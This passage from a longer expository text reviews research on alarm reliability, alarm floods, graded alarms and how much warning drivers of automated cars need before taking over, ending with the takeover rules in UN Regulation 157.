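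Participants whose alarms were true half the time or less did worse on the other task, completing an average of about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They arguably checked the alarms too much. Participants whose alarms were 90% true mostly obeyed them without checking, even though this gave them the same chance of a mistake as ignoring alarms that were 90% false. Participants seem to have been more afraid of missing a fault than of reworking a good container, though both mistakes had the same penalty.

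Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder, so that it took about 14 seconds, but this changed little. Adding a third task had a larger effect. When only 10% of alarms were true, participants now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. An operator's spare attention seems to matter more than how long a check takes.

Workload also affected reliance. In the second experiment, when the share of silent periods that were safe fell from 98% to 93%, participants went from almost never checking during silence to checking about 40% of the time. With the third task added, the same fall raised checking to only about 9%. There was no sign in these experiments that false alarms reduce reliance, contrary to what Dixon and colleagues found. But the groups with the most false alarms also had the fewest misses, which makes such an effect hard to detect.

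An eight-second check would use most of the 10-second handback budget in the roadworks example. Real alarms may also be less reliable than any in these experiments. The worst alarm that Manzey and colleagues tested was right once in 10 alerts, while the alarm in the threshold calculation was right once in 22.

### Alerts with a visible cause

An early alert's effect on the operator's trust may depend on whether the operator can see what caused it. Lees and Lee tested their distinction between random false alarms and unnecessary but understandable ones on 64 drivers in a simulator. Every driver met the same 17 events during a 27-minute drive. Twelve were harmless, such as a parking car adjusting its position. Four required the driver to brake or steer, and in the final event a parked car suddenly pulled out.

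One group had no collision warning, and another heard a warning only for the five dangerous events. The other two groups each heard 17 warnings, 12 of them unneeded. In one of these groups, the unneeded warnings came with the harmless events, while in the other they came 100 metres before or after the events, with no obvious cause. In both groups 29% of the warnings were needed, so the two systems are equivalent under basic signal detection theory.

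| | Warnings with a visible cause | Warnings without one |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers braked after an unneeded warning | 82% | 35% |
| Average loss of speed | 3.35 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The first two rows partly reflect the events themselves, since a car edging into the road is a reason to slow down even without a warning. The drivers' later behaviour is better evidence. When a real danger developed gradually, drivers who had heard understandable warnings braked more often than any other group, including those whose system had never been wrong. Drivers who had heard random warnings braked less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. Trust in the system that gave understandable warnings was also about as high as trust in the accurate system, which scored 3.3. In the final, sudden event, the groups did not differ measurably.

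The experiment's drives were short and had far more warnings than drivers normally hear. Lees and Lee cite a road test with about one warning per 100 miles, and acknowledge that drivers may find even understandable warnings annoying after long exposure. Extra braking for harmless events might also surprise the driver behind. Still, the experiment is good evidence that unnecessary alerts don't always erode trust.

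An early request to take over before visible roadworks resembles the understandable warnings, while a request made because the software cannot read lane markings that look clear to the driver resembles the random ones. Masking makes early alerts more likely to seem random. When the invented autopilot reaches 60% of its control authority, for example, the wings are still level and the pilot sees nothing wrong. The alert could include what the system has detected, such as that the autopilot is holding the wheel far to the right. This might give the pilot the missing context, but Lees and Lee did not test explanations.

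### Alarm floods

The laboratory experiments presented one alarm at a time. In a large plant, a single fault can disturb hundreds of measurements, each with its own threshold, and cause an alarm flood.

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, about five hours after a lightning storm had upset the plant. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Checking each alarm for eight seconds, as in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, would have taken them more than 18 minutes, even with the alarms split evenly between them.

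*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no adequate overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The summary also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The excessive number of alarms was therefore one of several failures, and fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

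In an alarm flood, every alarm may correctly report that a level is too high or a flow too low, and the operators still cannot find the one that points to the cause. Making each alarm more accurate would hardly help them. Operators have only a few minutes to attend to all the alarms, so a designer has to consider how many will arrive together and which of them the operator could do without. The same is true of an AI agent's requests for approval.

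### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the evidence of danger barely crosses the threshold or is overwhelming. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, also indicates how likely the danger is. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested such alarms on people who did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers indicated a problem. An automated monitor indicated how likely a problem was, using either colours or synthetic speech. The paper concluded that these displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

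Suppose that one in 22 alerts is real on average, and that the system labels two of the 22 "danger likely" and the other 20 "danger possible". If the real one is among the "likely" alerts 80% of the time, a "likely" alert is right 40% of the time (0.8 ÷ 2) and a "possible" alert 1% of the time (0.2 ÷ 20). The operator can then stop other work for a "likely" alert and only glance at the instruments for a "possible" one. The system needs no better sensors, since it only passes on information that a plain alarm leaves out. The risk is that the operator stops glancing at the instruments for "possible" alerts, which still include one in five of the real dangers.

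The evidence on graded alarms is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information to check. In a dissertation on conflict alerts, Colcombe found that grading did not make up for the harm done by a lower alert threshold. Systems with more false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory, with or without grades. Sounds also tended to pull attention to the alert at the expense of the other task. These results are compatible, because a grade can help people decide what to do about an alert, but a loud sound may interrupt their work before they can use the grade.

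In *The alarm problem and directed attention in dynamic fault management* (1995), David Woods treated an alarm as a request to look at something else, made to a person who is usually busy with another problem. The person has to judge whether the request is worth the interruption. With a plain buzzer, they can only find out by stopping to look, so they have already been interrupted by the time they know whether it was justified.

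Woods argued that a signal should carry partial information, such as what it concerns and how serious it is, in a form the operator can take in without leaving the current task. Whether to switch tasks also depends on what the operator is doing. A pilot in cruise can look into a slow fuel leak at once, but a pilot ten seconds from touchdown should probably land first. An alarm threshold fixed in advance does not vary with the operator's task, so even a correct alarm can come at the wrong moment.

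This is an argument about design, supported by cases from control rooms and similar workplaces, not a measured effect. It also assumes that the operator is attentive enough to notice a quiet signal and knows the process well enough to interpret it. A driver absorbed in a film may miss the signal, and needs a loud interruption if the car is close to its operating limit.

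## How much warning a driver needs

A loud takeover request will probably get the attention of a driver absorbed in a film, but the driver still has to do several things before the car is safely under control. Takeover time includes most of these steps, but the time budget needs to be long enough for slow drivers, as well as average ones, to complete all of them.

### The stages of a takeover

A driver who has been watching a film goes through roughly six stages:

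1. Notice the request and recognise what it means.
2. Look up at the road.
3. Get ready to drive, by putting down the phone, sitting up, and moving hands and feet to the controls.
4. Understand the traffic, including whether there is a gap in the next lane.
5. Steer or brake.
6. Steady the car, since the first input may be too strong.

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, timed several of these stages in a real car on a Swedish test track. The car seemed to drive itself, but a hidden driver in the back controlled it. The 33 participants, all Volvo employees, sat at the wheel and could use a phone, magazine or tablet. After half an hour, the car signalled them to take over, either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach a stationary balloon car. A vehicle in front hid the balloon car until about 3 seconds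 before the collision would occur, then swerved away. To switch off the automation, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel.

| Average time after the request | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the instrument display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
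| Eyes on the road for good | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

On average, these drivers touched the wheel before they looked at the road. They then looked away, and in the group with the later request their eyes did not settle on the road until 3 seconds after their hands reached the wheel. A car that released the controls as soon as it detected a hand would often give them to a driver who had not yet seen the traffic. Steering and pedal sensors are still useful for predicting takeover time, and Liang and colleagues rate them among the best-tested inputs for that purpose.

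Drivers must also understand that they are now responsible for driving. In an earlier experiment by Victor and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues describe, people supervised a car that steered almost perfectly by itself and gave no warning before a similar conflict. About a third of them crashed, and those who did said they had expected the car to act. None of the 33 drivers who received a takeover request crashed, and all but one said they had realised they had to act. The request probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because another 15 people avoided the balloon car without one. They drove the same route with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but leaves the steering to the driver.

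### What the main experiments measured

Many studies use a time budget of 7 seconds, which goes back to a 2013 simulator experiment. In it, Gold and colleagues gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h either 5 or 7 seconds to deal with a hazard. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. Both groups took over with time to spare, but they did not drive well afterwards. Pipkorn and colleagues report that they started steering later than people who had driven by hand throughout, by 0.86 seconds with the 5-second budget and 1.47 seconds with the 7-second budget, and that they braked and steered with two to three times as much force. Gold and colleagues noted that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with 7 seconds.

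Part of that gap may come from how the experiment compared the groups. In most simulator studies, the request comes when the hazard appears. The manual drivers already have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, while the others still have to get ready. Pipkorn and colleagues made the request at least 6 seconds before the balloon car came into full view, so everyone was ready by then. Drivers with the later request started steering about 0.3 seconds later than the cruise control group, and drivers with the earlier request started about 0.4 seconds sooner. The test-track drivers also had more time than Gold's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra seconds and how much from making the request before the hazard appeared.

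Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. In their simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until the car asked them to take over. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers took longer when they were reading, and their times varied more. The longest times show designers what to expect from people who see no reason to hurry, but they don't prove that anybody needed 25 seconds, because a driver with no deadline may have been finishing a paragraph. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton says that designers should accommodate the full range of response times rather than the mean or median.

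The broadest evidence is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The takeover tasks varied widely, which explains much of the range. In one study, participants braked when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown. Because each figure is a group average, some individual drivers must have fallen outside this range.

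Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound added to, or used instead of, a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

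The rows on traffic and sound come from only a few studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious and take over sooner than they have to. The large effect of a handheld device fits other work by Zhang and colleagues, in which drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request. Banning handheld devices might therefore save more time than improving the alert.

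A quick takeover is not necessarily a safe one. A startled driver can brake hard within a second and still put the car in danger. *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles* tested 24 people in a moving simulator and found that 3 seconds' warning led to the fastest reactions but also a high perceived workload.

### Why the average misleads

No driver can take over in less than a few tenths of a second, but takeover times have no upper limit. Most are therefore short and a few are far longer, a pattern statisticians call a long right tail.

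An invented example shows what happens when a designer ignores the tail. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 3 seconds and a sigma of 0.6, the spread given earlier for the autopilot's operators. The mean is 3.6 seconds, and 38% of drivers take longer than that. The table compares this distribution with a symmetrical bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation.

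| Time budget | Late drivers per 1,000, long tail | Late drivers per 1,000, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 197 | 276 |
| 7 s | 79 | 75 |
| 10 s | 22 | 3 |
| 15 s | 4 | 0 |

The two curves agree at 7 seconds, so an experiment that gave drivers that much warning could hardly distinguish them. At 10 seconds, a designer who assumed the bell curve would expect 3 late drivers but get 22. Those 22 matter most because crashes come from the slowest drivers.

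On the test track, three of the 16 drivers given the 18-second request needed 10 seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two failed at the first attempt, either by missing the buttons or by letting go too soon. One was using a phone and a notebook with both feet up on the seat. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have reacted too late, or even crashed, with a 9-second request. UN rules let a car begin a minimal risk manoeuvre 10 seconds after the request, so the car might have started to stop before they were ready.

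Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a larger spread, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. Anything that slows the average driver by a second, such as holding a phone, will therefore probably slow the slowest drivers by more. They caution against using their averages to set a safe time budget, because rare extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, hardly appear in the data.

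### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Takeover time depends partly on the time budget, which is how long the driver is given to take over. Zhang and colleagues quote average takeover times for the four most common budgets from Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies. Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6, and 3.04 when they had 7.

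Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. A driver with 3 seconds of warning acts as fast as possible, while one with 15 seconds can check the mirrors and adjust the seat first, and will usually drive better as a result. They therefore argue that a short average takeover time shouldn't necessarily be a design target.

Estimates of the size of the effect differ. In a review by McDonald and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, each extra second of budget adds about 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. That would make drivers with the 18-second request about 2.4 seconds slower than those with the 9-second request, but the measured difference was only 0.6 seconds and could be due to chance. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers in the earlier studies were waiting for the hazard to become urgent, while theirs were responding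 to the request itself. The display may also have narrowed the difference, because it showed both groups the same deadline, with a shrinking bar that counted down 6 seconds in which to switch off the automation.

This effect complicates the sum that sets the budget. Suppose a driver takes 3 seconds with a 7-second budget, and an engineer wants a takeover buffer of 6 seconds. The engineer adds the two and sets a budget of 9 seconds. If each extra second of budget adds 0.27 seconds, the driver now takes 3.5 seconds and has 5.5 left, half a second less than planned. To leave the full 6 seconds, the budget has to be about 9.7:

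time budget = (1.11 + 6) ÷ (1 − 0.27) = 9.7 seconds

The part of this driver's takeover time that does not depend on the budget is 1.11 seconds (3 − 0.27 × 7). The correction is small at a slope of 0.27, but if drivers used up 80% of every added second, a longer budget would hardly help.

### How large the buffer should be

Liang and colleagues searched two databases for work published from 2010 to 2025 and reviewed 100 articles to find how a designer should choose a time budget. They found 23 influences on takeover time, 38 ways of judging how well a takeover went, and recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. They concluded that no fixed budget can suit every driver and situation. The suitable budget also depends on speed. One study they cite found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

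One estimate of a good buffer comes from ten experiments that reported both a takeover time and a recommended time budget. The buffer is the budget minus the takeover time. The recommended budget averaged 8.65 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, leaving an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. On this estimate, the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

This estimate is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. In eight of the ten experiments, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. For instance, Gold and colleagues tested 5 and 7 seconds and recommended at least 7, and another team tested up to 15 seconds and recommended 15. The average therefore depends heavily on which budgets researchers tested. It is better evidence that drivers benefit from several seconds beyond the takeover time than that 6 seconds is enough.

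Liang and colleagues also propose that takeover quality follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. As the budget grows past the takeover time, they understand more and drive more smoothly. Beyond some point, extra time stops helping and the outcome slowly gets worse. Nobody has yet fitted this curve to data, but Liang and colleagues describe the simulator experiments and statistical models needed to test the hypothesis.

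The left side of the curve is well supported, since many experiments find worse driving with very short budgets. The right side depends on what "outcome" includes. Liang and colleagues combine safety with comfort, efficiency and satisfaction, and expect safety to stay high while the experience gets worse as the budget lengthens. The position of the peak then depends on how much weight each part gets, so researchers could disagree about the best budget even if they agreed on every measurement. Suppose lengthening the budget from 15 to 30 seconds raises a safety score from 95 to 96 and lowers satisfaction from 80 to 60. With equal weights, the total falls from 87.5 to 78, but if safety counts for 98% of the total, it rises from 94.7 to 95.3.

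### Adapting the budget to the driver

A car that could predict each driver's takeover time could give slow drivers a longer budget without making everyone else wait. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) looked for the buffer such a car should add to the predicted time. In a simulator, 57 people aged 18 to 72 each took back control nine times at 100 km/h and changed lanes around a collision ahead. The researchers set traffic at 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and gave participants easier or harder memory tasks before the request. The request always came 7 seconds before the car would have reached the collision. After each takeover, participants said how much more or less time they would have liked.

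Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic made drivers brake harder, come closer to the obstacle and feel less safe. Drivers did best and were most satisfied with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds. They generally wanted more than the 7 seconds they had, and slower drivers wanted more than fast ones:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who took 2 seconds would typically want about 7.9, and one who took 5 seconds about 10.4.

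The experiment fixed the budget at 7 seconds rather than varying the buffer directly, so the buffer was whatever time remained after the driver took over. Only drivers who took over within 2 seconds had a buffer of more than 5. They may have done well because they were skilful or had an easy scene, and might have done just as well with less time. The result is consistent with a good buffer of 5 to 6 seconds but does not establish it, and the experiment did not test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

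Liang and colleagues used these preferences to build a simple rule, which adds 6.35 seconds to takeover times of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. Its average error in matching the budgets participants had asked for was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. That gain is modest, and 7 seconds was a weak baseline because most participants wanted more. A fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have done about as well. The researchers also tested the rule on the same preferences they had used to build it. Another problem is that the rule gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one with 3.1 gets only 8.4. The formula above would avoid this drop.

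No participant drove with an adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown. A real car would also have to predict the takeover time before making the request, and its predictions would be least accurate for the people who most need extra time, such as the driver who misses the buttons. Adaptation also works only for hazards the car detects early. If another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car can't give any driver extra time.

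### Can a request come too early?

The argument against very early requests is that drivers may mistake them for false alarms. Liang and colleagues' review cites Huang and Pitts's *Takeover requests for automated driving* (2022) for this danger. That experiment compared only warnings of 4 and 7 seconds, so it cannot show what happens after a much earlier request.

It does show that 4 seconds is too little. Huang and Pitts put 24 students in a simulator, where roadworks blocked the middle lane of three and traffic was coming up from behind on both sides. The students had to move into the lane with more room. With 4 seconds' warning they took over slightly faster than with 7 (an average of 1.75 seconds against 1.79, according to the review), but drove worse afterwards. So with the longer warning, they used almost all of the extra 3 seconds to plan and carry out the lane change.

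Drivers on the test track were better prepared with 18 seconds of warning than with 9, which suggests that 18 seconds was not too early. Of the 16 drivers with the earlier request, 12 spotted the balloon car when it was briefly visible from the top of a hill, compared with 6 of the 17 with the later request. Those with the earlier request also slowed down a little, steered more gently, and began steering 3.2 seconds before reaching the car, compared with 2.5 seconds for the others. They looked away from the road for longer after the request, but they had time to do so.

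Tan and Zhang (2022), in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers’ situation awareness*, tested requests up to a minute ahead. Because of the pandemic they worked online. At home, 30 people played a game on their phones while a computer showed a self-driving car approaching a motorway exit. After the request they watched a video of the road and pressed the space bar when they felt ready to take over. The video then stopped, and they answered 12 questions about the car's speed, its indicators and the vehicles around it. Everyone experienced 12 different lead times, four of which appear here:

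| Request before the exit | Average takeover time | Correct answers | Rating of the timing (1 = far too early, 9 = far too late) | Missed the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 4.5 s | 64% | 7.3 | 3 of 30 |
| 16 s | 11.0 s | 84% | 5.1 | 5 of 29 |
| 30 s | 17.0 s | 75% | 3.3 | 2 of 28 |
| 60 s | 26.8 s | 67% | 2.9 | 3 of 28 |

Participants knew much more about the traffic after a 16-second request than after a 6-second one. With longer warnings the raw scores fell, which looks like the right side of the inverted U. Tan and Zhang found no significant fall beyond 16 seconds once they had adjusted for the order of the trials and for how much time was left at the takeover. Adjusting for time left may hide some of the harm, since one of the main effects of a long warning is to change how early people take over. But a poor score is less dangerous when the driver takes over early. The average participant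 took control 33 seconds before the exit after a 60-second request, and only 1.5 seconds before it after a 6-second request. In a real car, a driver could spend those 33 seconds learning about the traffic.

Three of the 28 participants missed the exit even with a minute's warning, the same number as with 6 seconds. Some people evidently waited too long to take over, so a single early request is not enough for everyone. A reminder might have helped them, but this experiment did not include one.

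These results bear differently on three complaints about early requests:

- **Worse safety.** Neither 18 seconds on the track nor 60 seconds online clearly made drivers less safe. Pampel, Large and colleagues (2019), in *Getting the driver back into the loop*, compared 5 seconds with 50 among 16 people in a simulator, and found better control of speed and a better understanding of the situation after the long request. On the other side, the 2025 paper by Liang and colleagues cites an experiment with two-stage warnings in which drivers turned more of their attention back to their other task when the interval was 9 seconds than when it was 7.
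- **Annoyance.** Participants in the online study rated requests 30 or 60 seconds ahead as early. They trusted and accepted them at least as much as the 16-second request, however, so the early timing does not seem to have bothered them much.
- **Inefficiency.** A driver who takes over 33 seconds before an exit loses half a minute of reading. That is a real cost if it happens at every junction, but a small one compared with a crash.

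Tan and Zhang recommend asking the driver to take over 16 to 30 seconds before an exit, and the test-track results fit that range. When the limit is at a known place, such as an exit, a tunnel or mapped roadworks, there is little reason to give only 7 seconds' warning.

Uncertain hazards make it harder to choose when a car should request help. A request made 30 seconds before a lorry might change lanes will often prove unnecessary, and drivers may then respond less to the next one. This risk comes from the weak evidence behind an early request, not from the length of the warning. The experiments by Pipkorn, Huang, Tan and their colleagues don't show how early a car should request help in such cases, because the balloon car, the roadworks and the exit were always there, so every request was necessary.

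### What alert volunteers cannot show

Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, only five used a real car. A simulator cannot hurt anyone, so participants may feel less need to hurry than they would on a road. Liang and colleagues calculated that 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's meta-analysis. The drivers and their tasks may also have differed, so the gap alone does not show that simulators make people respond more slowly.

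Other features of the experiments also speed up people's responses. Huang and Pitts trained their students for ten minutes and then gave them 28 requests in a little over an hour. In Eriksson and Stanton's study, according to The Engineer, a request came every 30 to 45 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues waited half an hour before the request they measured, but they had told drivers to be ready at any time and let them practise beforehand. A commuter might drive for three months before getting an urgent request. Zhang and colleagues found that even one previous takeover made people a second faster, and that anticipating the request saved about half a second.

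The volunteers were also awake, sober and willing to cooperate. In the few studies that asked drivers to keep their eyes closed before the request, takeover took 1.2 seconds longer, but resting during an experiment is not the same as being fast asleep after a night shift. Averages can also leave out the worst cases, because a participant who never responds has no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues point out that excluding such people makes the average too low.

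Small experiments are also poor at measuring rare failures. If none of 33 drivers crashes, the true crash rate in that situation could still be as high as 9%, by the usual 95% standard. The 513 crash-free takeovers in the adaptive budget experiment lower that limit to about 0.6%, if each one counts as independent. To show that fewer than 1 takeover in 10,000 ends in a crash, researchers would need about 30,000 takeovers without one, several times the number of participants in all 129 studies. Pipkorn and colleagues call for data from ordinary driving, which could eventually provide that many takeovers if enough cars on the road have these systems.

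## Deadlines, acknowledgement and what happens when nobody takes over

Tan and Zhang found that some drivers miss the deadline even with a minute's warning, so a car that hands back control needs a plan for when the driver doesn't take over. The plan is usually a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop at the side of the road.

### The handover as a protocol

Pilots who share a cockpit have a routine for handing over. One says "you have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the opening words before letting go. Somebody is flying the aircraft throughout, because neither pilot assumes that the other has heard. A car can follow a similar protocol:

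1. Announce: the car issues a takeover request and keeps driving.
2. Wait: it gives the driver a set time to respond.
3. Escalate: if nothing happens, it adds a stronger signal, such as a vibrating seat.
4. Confirm: it checks that the driver has hold of the controls and is paying attention.
5. Release: it stops steering and shows the driver that it has done so.
6. Fall back: if it cannot confirm by the deadline, it skips the release and brings itself to a stop.

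An autopilot that sounds an alarm as it disconnects goes straight from the first step to the fifth.

Confirming that the driver has taken over involves the same kind of trade-off as setting an alert threshold. The car may hand control to someone who has only brushed against the wheel if the test is lenient, or keep steering while an alert driver is trying to swerve if the test is strict.

The fallback also brings the driver's deadline forward. A car that waits until it reaches its operating limit has no room left to stop, so the request has to come earlier:

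time needed before the limit = time to wait for the driver + time to stop

### What a reliable fallback changes

With a fallback, a missed takeover request usually ends in a stop instead of a possible crash. The designer therefore has less reason to make requests very early, on weak evidence.

This example uses the invented drivers whose takeover times have a median of 3 seconds and a long right tail. An unnecessary request counts as 1 unit of harm, an unplanned stop as 20 and a crash as 1,000. We assume, pessimistically, that every late takeover without a fallback is a crash, and that the fallback works 99% of the time. With the fallback, a late takeover does about 30 units of harm on average instead of 1,000 (0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1,000).

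| Time the driver gets | Late drivers per 1,000 | Harm per request, no fallback | Harm per request, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 79 | 79 | 2.4 |
| 10 s | 22 | 22 | 0.7 |
| 15 s | 4 | 4 | 0.1 |

Suppose giving drivers 15 seconds instead of 7 causes five extra unnecessary requests for every necessary one. Without a fallback, the longer warning prevents 75 units of harm, which is clearly worth the five extra requests. With a fallback, it prevents only about 2 units, so the shorter warning is better unless the fallback fails more than about one time in 20.

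That reliability is hard to express as a single number. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a measure for cars that cannot rely on a driver. It is called transferability, and it is the probability that the car switches to its fallback safely and within the time the fault allows. The paper argues that a success rate means little without the conditions behind it, including the type of fault, the traffic at that moment and the kind of stop. For example, if a fallback succeeds 99.9% of the time in dry weather and 90% in snow, and one request in 20 comes in snow, the overall rate is 99.4% even though one stop in ten fails in snow. Requests are also likely to cluster in bad conditions, because bad conditions push cars past their operating limits.

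### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping does little harm on an empty hard shoulder but may do a great deal in a live lane. If a car stops in fog where drivers can see 50 metres ahead, a lorry driver coming up behind it at 80 km/h may not be able to stop in time. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 63 metres.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe a stopped car as being in the state with the least risk in the circumstances, which may still be unsafe. They list nearly 30 reasons a car might have to stop, including sensor faults, lost radio connections, flash ice, flooding, local fog and passengers interfering with the car. Several of these would also make the stopped car harder to see or avoid. They cite earlier researchers who judged such stops by how often they happen, how risky the car's position is and how reliably somebody resolves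 the situation. A fleet that often stops in low-risk places may therefore be safer than one that rarely stops but does so in the fast lane.

A car has options between stopping at once and driving on normally. Kröger and Brettin discuss cars that "limp" to a better place at reduced speed, and others have proposed a narrower set of operating conditions for a damaged car. But limping depends on the car identifying the fault. A car that has lost one of two power supplies can probably reach the next exit, while one that detects a possible sensor fault may be safer standing still.

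Somebody then has to get the car moving again, and Kröger and Brettin find the rules vague about how. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its stopped state only after its self-checks, or a human operator on board or remote, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. The rules leave the detailed procedure to the manufacturer. If the car has no driver on board, this is a second handback, now to a remote operator who may be looking after several vehicles. After a long quiet spell, that operator must suddenly understand one of them from incomplete data. Bainbridge described plant operators in much the same position. Kröger and Brettin expect mistakes to be likely at first and to become rarer with experience, but they reason from possible scenarios and did not test any operators. The remote operator at least starts with a stationary car, although one stopped in a live lane still needs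 quick attention.

An airliner cannot stop in the air, because its wings need airspeed to produce lift. An autopilot can usually do no more than hold steady flight, and it may have lost the sensors or control authority it needs for that. The closest equivalent to stopping is Garmin's Autoland, approved in 2020 for a small aircraft, which picks an airport and lands there if the pilot is incapacitated. It takes minutes rather than seconds, and it relies on an aircraft that still flies properly.

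### The timetable in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 turns this protocol into fixed deadlines. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the version in force since January 2023. The supplements summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mostly clarify other matters, such as data recording and lane changes. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and defines when the car has to issue one:

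| What happens | When the request must come |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before it if the driver never responds |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a fallen load | As soon as the car detects it |
| A failure that stops the system meeting the regulation | As soon as the car detects it |
| The driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt | At once |
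| The driver seems unavailable, for example asleep | After no more than 15 seconds of a separate warning |

The last row covers continuous checks that the driver is available. At any moment, the car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the previous 30 seconds.

The request starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and the car's own screens stop showing films or games. Within 4 seconds, the car must escalate the request and include a vibration or similar signal the driver can feel. Meanwhile, it keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It may begin the manoeuvre immediately if there is a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

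During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It must choose the least risky stopping place it can reach. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, while one approved only for lower speeds may stop in its own lane. The car then stays there until a person moves it, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again. This inconvenience may discourage drivers from ignoring requests to take over.

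For a planned event, these rules imply a minimum distance. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit, which is 14.5 seconds away at full speed. Braking at a gentler 2 m/s² increases the distance to 687 metres, or 19 seconds. A lane change would add more. The rule for planned events therefore produces warnings close to, or within, the range of 16 to 30 seconds that Tan and Zhang recommended, although those figures do not appear in the regulation.

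In an unplanned event, the car may reach the hazard less than 10 seconds after it asks the driver to take over. The regulation's 10 seconds are how long the car must normally wait before it begins the manoeuvre. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, which it would reach in 5.5 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, so the car has to start within 1.9 seconds, before most drivers could take over. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for stopping. It must be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, so its maximum speed depends on how far ahead its sensors can see. If only harder braking would avoid a collision, it performs an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. The driver's response matters for what happens afterwards.

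### What counts as taking over

Under Regulation 157, a driver can end a takeover request in several ways. The simplest is to switch the system off with its own control while in control of the steering. The switch needs some protection against accidental presses, such as requiring a double press. The driver can also steer firmly enough to override the system, or brake or accelerate with a hand on the wheel.

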